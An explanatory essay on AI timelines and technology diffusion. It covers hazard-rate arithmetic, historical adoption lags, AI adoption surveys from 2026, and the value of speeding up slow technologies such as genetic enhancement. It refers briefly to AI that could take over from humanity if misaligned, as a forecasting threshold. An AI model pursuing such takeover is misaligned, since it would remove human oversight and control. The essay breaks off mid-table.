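# How AI forecasts should weigh technological effects that are slow to spread or unlikely to happen

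## What AI forecasts estimate, and where slow and unlikely effects enter

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and how it will then affect the world. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, extrapolate trends in computing power and test scores, and write year-by-year scenarios. Governments, companies and funders use the results to decide what to prepare for and how quickly.

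Two kinds of technological effect are hard to include in such estimates. A late effect is fairly likely to happen but takes many years to reach its full size, while an unlikely effect has only a small probability of happening at all. Some forecasters and researchers claim that AI forecasts systematically give both kinds less weight than their probability, size and timing warrant. They say this distorts both the forecasts and the decisions people base on them.

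### Timelines as distributions

An AI timeline is better understood as a probability distribution over the year of arrival than as the single date people tend to ask for. It puts some probability on each future year, and perhaps some on never. Forecasters differ in which event they try to date, but the one that matters most here is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the threshold roughly where AI could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks that point because it matters for planning, since projects that mature after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

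A small example gives the vocabulary. Suppose that in any year the chance of transformative AI arriving, given that it has not arrived yet, is 5 percent. That conditional chance is the hazard rate. The probability of getting through one year without transformative AI is then 0.95, through two years 0.95 × 0.95, and through t years

S(t) = 0.95^t

where S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t. It is 60 percent at ten years, 36 percent at twenty and 13 percent at forty. The median is the point at which arrival becomes as likely as not, and here it falls at ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. The mean, which is the average wait with each possible wait weighted by its probability, is 1/0.05, or 20 years. It exceeds the median because a minority of very late arrivals pulls the average up. The single most likely year, the mode, is the very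 first one, since arrival in any later year requires that all the earlier years passed without it. Even so, that first year has only a 5 percent chance of being the one.

So a forecaster could honestly describe this one distribution as "most likely next year", "about 2040" or "twenty years on average". People do confuse these measures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

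Nobody's timeline has a constant hazard rate. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval (which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability) runs from 3 years to 100 years. Counting from 2026, those figures imply an average hazard of about 3.5 percent a year for the first three years, a little over 6 percent for the next nine, and less than 2 percent from then until the end of the interval. One possible reason for the fall is that if transformative AI has still not arrived by the 2040s, the problem was probably harder than it looked, so arrival in the following year is no longer especially likely. The mean is nearly useless for a distribution like this, because the tenth of the probability that lies beyond a century adds at least ten years to it, and a forecaster who allows any chance that transformative AI never arrives has no finite mean at all.

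### How wide the published timelines are

Even Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027* and one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival, gives a broad distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution, as Ord quotes it, peaks in 2028, with a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and about 10 percent of the probability lies more than 25 years out. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, with 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent in all later terms.

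Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast more than once. In January 2026, his group, the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it could not confidently predict a specific year. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is an earlier milestone than Ord's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full distributions, with his median at November 2027.

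The largest revision came in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The group's members now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts across the board before 2028. Kokotajlo gave that same milestone a 27 percent chance by 2028 in the distribution Ord quotes. Ord treats that older distribution as current, so his own figures predate the revision.

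Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the group's change but keeps the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), rejects much of the basis for the short forecasts. He argues from internal usage data at OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI completes reliably in real work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. His evidence concerns task length and includes little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both sets of measurements could be right.

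Forecasts from outside this group vary even more. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The most recent large survey of AI researchers is from 2023. Its median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median for the same question a year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

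| Forecaster | Milestone | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 10% within 3 years | 2038 | 10% beyond 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Ord | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% within 1 year | 2030 | 10% beyond 25 years |
| Alexander | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 25% after 2045 |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027 | November 2027 | 10% after April 2030 |
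| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | 10% by January 2027 | January 2029 | 10% after January 2050 |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated Coder | 10% by June 2027 | January 2030 | 10% after October 2070 |

For slow effects, the last column matters more than the one before it. In August, Eli Lifland gave even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive within three and a half years, but a 10% chance that it would take more than 44. The distant future can therefore still matter when the median is short. Individual forecasters differ greatly on this, and Kokotajlo's August row leaves little probability after 2030.

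These rows are not directly comparable because the AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional. The August figures assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both assumptions leave out the chance that a treaty, a national ban or another deliberate decision delays AI. An unconditional probability of arrival by 2030 would have to include that chance.

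### Late effects, unlikely effects, and technologies that are both

A timeline gives the date of an event, while an impact forecast estimates what AI will do to output, jobs, risk or some other outcome by a stated date. *AI 2027* opens with an impact forecast, predicting that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander's guess that AI will have automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s is another. An impact forecast usually contains a timeline and an assumption about how quickly the effects follow.

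The personal computer is an example of a late effect. Alexander estimates that it took only about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and nobody in the middle of that period would have called the outcome improbable. Forecasters call the time between a technology first working and its being used widely enough to matter a diffusion lag. Other effects are unlikely but quick. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists, among the things that might happen before advanced AI, a solar storm bad enough to knock out the world's electrical grid. Such a storm would probably not happen in any given decade, but if it did, the damage would be immediate.

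Genetic enhancement of human intelligence, another entry on Kokotajlo's list, is both late and unlikely. Researchers might never make it work, or governments might forbid it. If it does succeed, the children will still need two decades or more to grow up and train before they contribute to research. A forecaster who leaves it out because "it won't matter before AI" could mean that it probably won't happen or that it will come too late. The first reason requires an estimate of the probability that it happens at all, and the second requires an estimate of the wait, to set against the survival probability. Suppose, for illustration, that enhancement has a 10 percent chance of success and a 25-year wait. With the 5 percent hazard rate from the earlier example, the chance that it both works and matures before transformative AI is 0.10 × 0.28, or just under 3 percent. Doubling the chance of success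 would double that figure, and cutting the wait by thirteen or fourteen years would roughly double it.

### Where these effects enter a forecast

Some developments change when AI itself arrives. New computing hardware is the standard example. Kokotajlo's 2020 list includes optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and carbon nanotube transistors among the ways hardware might improve, and he notes that dramatic improvement would bring any given AI capability forward, while stagnation would delay it. In the earlier example, such a development changes the hazard rate. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of chip appears ten years from now and doubles the hazard from 5 to 10 percent a year. In the futures with the chip, the survival probability at twenty years drops from 36 percent to 21 percent. Averaged over all futures, it drops only to 34 percent, and the median moves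 by about four months, so a forecaster who looked only at the median could easily leave the chip out without noticing.

The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate the design and production of its own hardware, and its forecasters use their judgement to correct for this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead does so by limiting how long AI can take to get from the Automated Coder to outperforming top experts. For each simulated future, he picks the limit at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. Lifland shortens the same stretch of his forecast, partly for the same reason. These adjustments are rough, but they give some weight to an effect that nobody has modelled.

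Other developments can change the world in which transformative AI arrives, and therefore which policies would work then, without changing the arrival date. Kokotajlo observed in 2020 that people reasoning about advanced AI imagine by default that it will appear in a world basically like the present one, though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. With human cognitive enhancement, for example, even a small number of much more capable researchers might change how a population handles the arrival of transformative AI. Kokotajlo suggests that enhancement could also alter politics and increase the number of people able to do great harm. In a nearer-term example, Ord writes that if transformative AI comes in 2035, China may have built up its own chip industry in response to export controls, the leading AI companies may be different ones, and unemployment may be in double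 digits.

The same technology can affect a forecast in more than one way. Enhanced researchers, for example, might speed up AI research along with everything else, which would also shorten the timeline. Kokotajlo handled this overlap by tagging each item on his list with everything it might affect, including timelines, the technical difficulty of making AI safe, and policy.

The remaining effects are consequences of AI, most obviously a slow rise in productivity. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasts often treat as one: AI being capable of something, organisations deploying it, and society changing as a result. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as capability, was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that deployment might come long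 after capability, but it is not a measurement of the diffusion lag. Sarma and colleagues point out that reframing a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

Alexander estimates the lag directly. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that this gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. He gives no figure for the slow end because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. His median for the step from AGI to AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is four years. In most of the futures he expects, therefore, superhuman AI arrives while offices are still adopting human-level AI. A forecast of productivity in 2040 would have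 to account for both the spread of one technology and its replacement by another partway through.

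## How long technologies take to spread, and whether AI is different

Alexander's ten-year median for the diffusion gap relies on one precedent, the personal computer. Economists have measured the spread of many other technologies and modeled mathematically how use grows over time.

### The stages of diffusion and the curves that describe them

Diffusion starts when a technology first works, often in a laboratory or at a demonstration site. The first adopters tend to be people who have an unusual need for it or are unusually willing to tolerate its faults. Wide use follows if their experience is good and the price falls. Most organisations first fit the new tool into their existing routines, and only later change their buildings, jobs and procedures to make better use of it. In the last stage, the gains become large enough to show in national productivity statistics. Decades can separate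 one stage from the next, so a claim that a technology "took twenty years to spread" means little unless it specifies the stages at which the count starts and stops.

The standard description of the middle stages is the logistic curve, an S shape that the economist Zvi Griliches fitted to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and m is the midpoint, the year adoption reaches half its ceiling. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, or about 22 years for a technology with r = 0.2.

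The first few years of data give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate, r, but very little information about the ceiling, K, so it is hard to forecast eventual adoption from them. Suppose two technologies have each reached 2 percent of firms and both have r = 0.4, but one has a ceiling of 30 percent and the other a ceiling of 90 percent. After three years they have reached 5.8 and 6.3 percent, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. After fifteen years they have reached 29 and 81 percent.

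In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that explains where the S shape comes from. It uses a hazard rate, like the one in a timeline, except that the event is now one firm or person adopting. Among eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, the rate of adoption per year is

p + qF(t)

The coefficient of innovation, p, covers adoption that does not depend on what others do, such as a response to advertising or to an obvious need. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing users draw in new ones. A third parameter, M, is the number of eventual adopters, and multiplying it by F(t) gives a head count. Starting from nobody, the model yields

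F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration, the curve runs as follows.

| Years since launch | Share of eventual adopters who have adopted | Annual adoption rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 10 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 52% | 11% |
| 20 | 76% | 16% |
| 25 | 90% | 19% |
| 30 | 96% | 20% |

In year five, nine in ten of the technology's eventual users would not yet have adopted it, and an observer might well conclude that it had failed. Adoption reaches the halfway mark just before year fifteen. Doubling p would bring that forward to about year eleven, and doubling q to about year nine, so word of mouth matters more than a strong launch in this example.

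Both curves count adopters, so a firm that drafts one email a week with AI counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around it. Economists call the amount of use per adopter the intensive margin. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates it with telephones, using landline calls relative to a country's total output instead of the number of people with a phone. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic shape no longer fits once the data include intensity of use. Use per adopter can keep rising long after the number of adopters levels off.

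### What the historical record measures

The best-known estimate of how long technologies take to spread comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They built a growth model in which each technology reaches each country after some delay, then estimated the delays from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention (47 in the 2008 draft). The delays varied widely across technologies and countries, and were shorter for newer technologies.

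A later study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), extends the model to 25 technologies and 139 countries and separates how late a country adopts a technology from how intensively it uses it. Each country's use of a given technology over time roughly follows a common curve, shifted right if the technology came later and down if the country uses it less intensively. According to *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), a blog summary of the research, the mean adoption lag was 130 years for mechanical spindles, which the researchers date to 1779, and 110 years for a type of ship they date to 1788. Over time, the lags in poor countries moved closer to those in rich countries, while the gap in intensity widened.

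The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States. It is too long in one respect, because it includes many poor countries that old technologies took a century to reach. However, it covers only the time until a country adopts a technology, and most firms there start using it much later. The trend over time carries over to AI best. Comin and colleagues found that countries converged three times faster in their use of technologies developed since 1925 than in their use of older ones.

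Figures for one rich country, the United States, show the same acceleration. Federal Reserve governor Waller (2025) says in *Innovation At The Speed Of AI* that half of homes had electricity by 1920, about four decades after it was a curiosity for the wealthy, and 85 percent had it by 1945. Personal computers took 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones 6. Waller thinks AI is moving faster still. The comparison somewhat favours recent technologies, because a person can start using a smartphone the day they buy it, whereas wiring a house takes an electrician and a power station. None of these figures includes the time organisations needed to change how they worked.

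The electric motor is the classic case of that stage. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, traces how American factories adopted it. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. They reached half only around 1920. Early adopters mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order the work required, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

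All this required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked, so the delay lasted about forty years. David compared industries and found that growth in electric motor capacity statistically accounted for about half of a five-percentage-point acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. This association can't prove that motors caused the gain, but the timing fits the explanation that factories had to be rebuilt first.

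### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Reorganisation also involves investment that national accounts largely fail to record as output, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major technology also has to train staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures, and this work counts as investment because it brings benefits for years.

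If a firm with 100 workers producing 100 units assigns five of them to redesign its processes around new software, output may fall to 95. Measured productivity then drops 5 percent, although the five workers are building something of value. A year later, all 100 are back at their usual jobs and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity jumps, and statisticians credit the whole gain to efficiency, although part of it is a return on the previous year's uncounted investment. Over time, measured productivity dips below true productivity and later rises above it, roughly tracing a J.

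The three economists used stock prices to estimate the size of the hidden investment. If investors value firms at far more than their recorded assets, and the gap is larger in firms with more computer capital, that capital probably comes with unrecorded assets such as trained staff and redesigned processes. After correcting for the intangible investments that accompanied computer hardware and software, the economists estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. The method depends on stock prices being roughly right, so a bubble would make the hidden assets look larger than they are.

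Because of the J-curve, productivity figures can stay flat for years whether or not a technology will eventually matter a great deal. Forecasters need other evidence to distinguish the two cases, above all evidence on whether firms are reorganising.

### AI adoption in late 2026

AI is now common in American workplaces, though most people use little of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. So far, they find small and mixed effects on the labour market and what looks like a small effect on productivity. They think the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly has causes that predate generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and persistent effects on productivity eventually. The paper came out on 12 November, but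 they finished most of the analysis in June, and business use has risen since.

The Census Bureau surveys firms on whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the share had reached 25.0 percent by early December 2026. That was 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. These figures can't safely be compared with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function.

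Surveys of workers give higher figures, since a worker can use a chatbot even if their firm hasn't adopted AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes occasional from daily use. Other researchers have estimated hours of use, a closer measure of how intensively people use AI. *AI ökar tempot*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, reports one such estimate from an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their firms.

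| Measure | Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees using it at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% | Gallup |
| US business establishments using it in any function | Reported December 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US employees using it daily | August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Employees of AI-adopting organisations who strongly agree it has transformed work there | May 2026 | 14% | Gallup |
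| Share of US work hours in which people use it | Late 2025 | Just under 6% | Realtid |
| Executives who saw no effect on their firm's productivity in 2023–2025 | Winter 2025–26 | 89% | @IT |

Depending on the row, AI is either halfway through its spread or has barely begun. Some of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, and some from the stage of diffusion each one measures. Many people have tried AI, fewer use it regularly, and few workers report that it has transformed how their organisation works.

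Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a similar pattern among workers, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. In three-quarters of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but typically for a few tasks each. Even the tasks for which AI was most popular had adoption rates of only about 60 percent. Based on users' own estimates of the time they saved, the researchers calculated a productivity gain of about 5 percent.

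Self-reports like these are probably too high. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured gains lagged behind those they perceived. Either the J-curve or wishful thinking would produce such a lag. According to Realtid, the San Francisco Fed's analysts see few signs so far of the deep reorganisation that earlier technologies required. They compare the present to the mid-1990s, when firms had invested heavily in computers and the internet but the productivity boom had not yet appeared.

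At a Federal Reserve conference on AI in San Francisco on 16 November, the Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh, said the big questions were "about magnitude, scope, and timing", according to Reuters' *US Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists told him the pace of adoption depends more on firms than on the technology. They described use as "wide but shallow". They also warned that white-collar workers might experience a "China shock", a reference to the concentrated job losses in American manufacturing after Chinese imports surged in the 2000s. Adoption that is slow on average can still cause abrupt job losses in particular occupations.

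If firms set the pace of adoption, better models alone will not shorten the lag by much, and a forecaster should study budgets, contracts and management. But the pace varies greatly by industry. According to Gallup, 44 percent of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 8 to 17 percent in seven of the ten industries it tracks. Adoption in software and AI research would do the most to speed up AI development itself, so slow adoption in the national average would do little to slow that feedback loop.

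### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

The fullest case for a slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both men reviewed in draft, sets out their four stages: invention of new methods, innovation in products, adoption by users, and diffusion, which they define more narrowly than usual as changes to organisations, laws and norms. The stages depend on each other in both directions, because later stages build on earlier ones and developers learn what to fix only from real use.

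Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their model case. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because engineers had to prove every improvement on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor think much valuable work resembles driving more than chess, because organisations keep a lot of their knowledge unwritten or secret and laboratory tests can mislead. They cite the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

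Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that AI is spreading unusually fast. One survey found that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for the personal computer after three years. But a PC was expensive and many chatbots are free, and people used generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours in August 2024. They suggest that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use. The objection was fair, but if the San Francisco Fed's later figure of just under 6 percent is comparable, the share of work hours rose by more than half in little over a year, even measured from 3.5 percent.

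In a reply co-written by Alexander, the AI Futures Project argued that professionals were already using AI in sensitive work without waiting for their institutions to approve. It cited a figure that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but the survey covered only doctors who already used language models, so the figure is weak evidence about doctors in general. On learning from real use, the project noted that a teenager learns to drive in hours. If people can learn so much from so little practice, self-driving cars may have taken decades because current AI learns inefficiently, which could change, rather than because of anything permanent about driving.

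I find the second point the stronger one, in the sense that it attacks the mechanism of the slow forecast.

 

Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades depends on invention having to wait for deployment, and in some fields it plainly does not. Carollo and colleagues point to what they call the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and to coding tools that speed up AI research. In mathematics and much of programming, an AI system can check its own work without a field trial. In hospitals, courts and factories it cannot, so slow spread remains more plausible there.

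The first point depends on what counts as adoption. A doctor who consults a chatbot has adopted AI in one sense, but a hospital that lets software prescribe without a doctor has gone much further. Most of the evidence for rapid spread is about people consulting AI, while forecasts of mass automation assume that organizations will let it act without a person.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that AI's diffusion gap will be shorter than the PC's because AI has so far spread faster on nearly every measure, including company revenue. His main reason for expecting an even shorter gap is that AI could manage its own adoption. Firms that bought computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, but a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and train the staff. Such an AI could also plan the kind of redesign that, in David's account, factories needed to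 benefit fully from electricity.

Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. But he notes that regulation has delayed the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to build a record in lightly regulated jobs that will help it win approval elsewhere. The argument about self-managed adoption applies only to AI far more capable than most of what firms have used so far, so the shallow adoption of 2026 is weak evidence against it. The argument also doesn't account for owners who do not want to reorganise, or managers who would lose their positions by reorganising.

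An older version of the dispute is about timelines. In 2021 Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, gave deployment lag as a reason to expect long timelines, since most technologies take decades to go from first development to wide impact. The obvious reply is that an AGI timeline predicts when AGI will be developed, and slow deployment afterward doesn't change that date. But people can keep shaping a technology until it has wide effects, so for many decisions the date of wide impact is the useful one. The exception is an AI that could pursue its goals effectively without wide adoption.

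Ord's threshold for transformative AI includes both kinds of date. An AI able to take over from humanity might cross the threshold inside a single company, before it had spread much at all. Making half of all people permanently unemployable is closer to Barnett's concern, although people could become unemployable somewhat before employers finish replacing them. Doubling the rate of technological progress falls in between, because laboratories and engineering firms would have to adopt AI, but perhaps most offices would not.

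### Writing the delay as a distribution

A forecaster can include all this in an impact forecast as a probability distribution over the delay, with a minimum, a median and a long right tail. The minimum reflects steps that adopters cannot skip even when the product is excellent, such as signing contracts, connecting the product to existing systems and, for some uses, constructing buildings. The median comes from comparable technologies, adjusted for current adoption data. The tail covers regulation, equipment that owners will not replace early, and organisations that never manage to reorganise.

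Alexander gives a 25 percent point of three years and a median of ten for the diffusion gap, but no upper figure. A forecaster interested in futures where AI is still spreading after several decades has to estimate one separately. Suppose the minimum gap is one year. The 25 percent point is then two years above the minimum, and the median is nine years above it, or 4.5 times as far. If the time beyond the minimum follows a lognormal distribution, it is as likely to exceed its median by a given factor as to fall short of it by the same factor. The 75 percent point is then 9 × 4.5 years above the minimum, or more than 41 years in all. Someone who expects regulators to relent within 25 years would estimate a much shorter tail from the same two figures.

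Forecasts should also assume different delays for different effects. About four years after ChatGPT's release, 25% of US establishments reported using AI, a level the illustrative Bass curve took ten years to reach. A forecast of how many firms will use AI can therefore assume a short delay, but a forecast of national productivity should allow for the dip in the J-curve and for reorganisation, which took a long time in the factories David studied.

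A forecast of when AI will be widely used has to combine its arrival date with the time it takes to spread, and the two are probably related. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2045, and equally likely to take 3 or 20 years to spread. If the two are independent, wide use comes in 2033, 2048, 2050 or 2065, with a 25 percent chance of each. If an early arrival always goes with a quick spread, perhaps because the same rapid progress lets AI manage its own adoption, wide use comes in either 2033 or 2065. The chance of wide use by 2040 then rises from 25 to 50 percent, even though the separate odds for arrival and spread are unchanged.

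## What a late technology is worth if transformative AI may arrive first

Transformative AI may make a slow technology irrelevant before it matures, even if the technology has nothing to do with AI. Anyone deciding whether to fund such a technology needs to know what it would be worth and how much speeding it up would help. Genetic enhancement of human intelligence, which would take two decades or more, is a good test case because one of its advocates has published this calculation.

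### The objection and the reply

According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute trying to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity, and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough. He now promotes reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make choices about their future children's genomes. He thinks that if some parents used it to have much more intelligent children, some of those children might solve the problem he couldn't.

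The usual objection is that enhanced children would come too late. Benson-Tilsen estimates a built-in delay of at least 15 to 20 years, and a commenter on his post *New cause area* (2026) estimates 20 to 25 years before an enhanced child could be an active researcher. If AGI arrives within a decade or two, even children born today would barely have started work.

In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means an AI that can think flexibly about new problems and improve itself, and that would probably take over the world soon after its creation. But he doesn't think anyone should be more than about 80 percent confident that it will come that soon. An 80 percent chance within 15 years is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of just over 10 percent a year.

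His main argument is that the technology keeps a good deal of its value even on short timelines. Suppose that enhanced people would save the world in year 50, and that someone finds a way to bring this forward to year 40. The risk of catastrophe then falls by the probability that AGI arrives between those two years. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, that is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or 5.2 percentage points. At 10 percent a year, which he calls extremely aggressive, it is still about 1 point. He considers a single point very valuable, since human survival is at stake. (He also argues that very few people work on enhancement, which affects how much one more person could achieve but not what a year gained is worth.)

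### A formula for the gain from starting sooner

That example fixes the finishing dates in advance, but nobody knows how long the work would take. Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) allows for this. It considers any plan that would prevent an AI catastrophe if it finished in time. The plan starts s1 years from now if someone hurries it and s2 years from now otherwise. It then takes X years, where X is uncertain.

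Suppose that X turns out to be t. The early start finishes in year s1 + t and the late start in year s2 + t. If AI arrives before both dates, neither start helps, and if it arrives after both, either would have been soon enough. The early start makes a difference only when AI arrives between the two dates, which has probability S(s1 + t) − S(s2 + t). Averaging over all the possible delays gives

Gain = ∫ f(t) [S(s1 + t) − S(s2 + t)] dt

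where f(t) is the probability density of the delay, and the integral runs from zero upward.

Benson-Tilsen starts with a deliberately implausible example, in which AI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. If the plan is sure to finish within the century, finishing it a year sooner adds one percentage point to the chance that it finishes before AI arrives. This is true however long the plan takes, because AI is as likely to arrive in year 80 as in year 8.

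A constant hazard rate is different, because most of the probability falls early. It also simplifies the formula. If the hazard never changes, the chance of getting through a + b years without transformative AI is the chance of getting through a years times the chance of getting through b more, so S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b). The start dates then separate from the delay:

Gain = [S(s1) − S(s2)] × E[S(X)]

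The bracketed term is the probability that AI arrives between the two start dates. E[S(X)], the average of S over the possible delays, is the probability that AI does not arrive before the plan ends, counting from the plan's start. A long delay reduces the gain by lowering E[S(X)].

### Enhancement at different hazard rates

In Benson-Tilsen's main example, the plan starts when a method of enhancement first exists. For the next 20 years, the enhanced people have no chance of solving the problem. They then must complete ten research stages, one after another, which average two years each. The whole plan takes 40 years on average and has a 93 percent chance of finishing within 50.

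With a hazard of 5 percent a year, S(5) is 0.774 and S(10) is 0.599, so AI has a 17.5 percent chance of arriving between those start dates. The chance that it does not arrive during the first 20 years of the plan is 0.95^20, or 0.358. For one research stage of random length averaging two years, the chance is 1/(1 + 2λ), where λ = −ln 0.95 = 0.0513. This gives 0.907 per stage and 0.377 for all ten. E[S(X)] is therefore 0.358 × 0.377 = 0.135, and the gain from having the method in 5 years instead of 10 is 0.175 × 0.135 = 0.0236, or about 2.4 percentage points. Bringing it forward from year 15 to year 10 gains only 1.8 points, because AI is more likely to have arrived already by then.

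The result depends heavily on the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate per year | Plan finishes before AI, method in 5 years | Plan finishes before AI, method in 10 years | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 61% | 3.1 |
| 2% | 41% | 37% | 3.9 |
| 3% | 26% | 22% | 3.7 |
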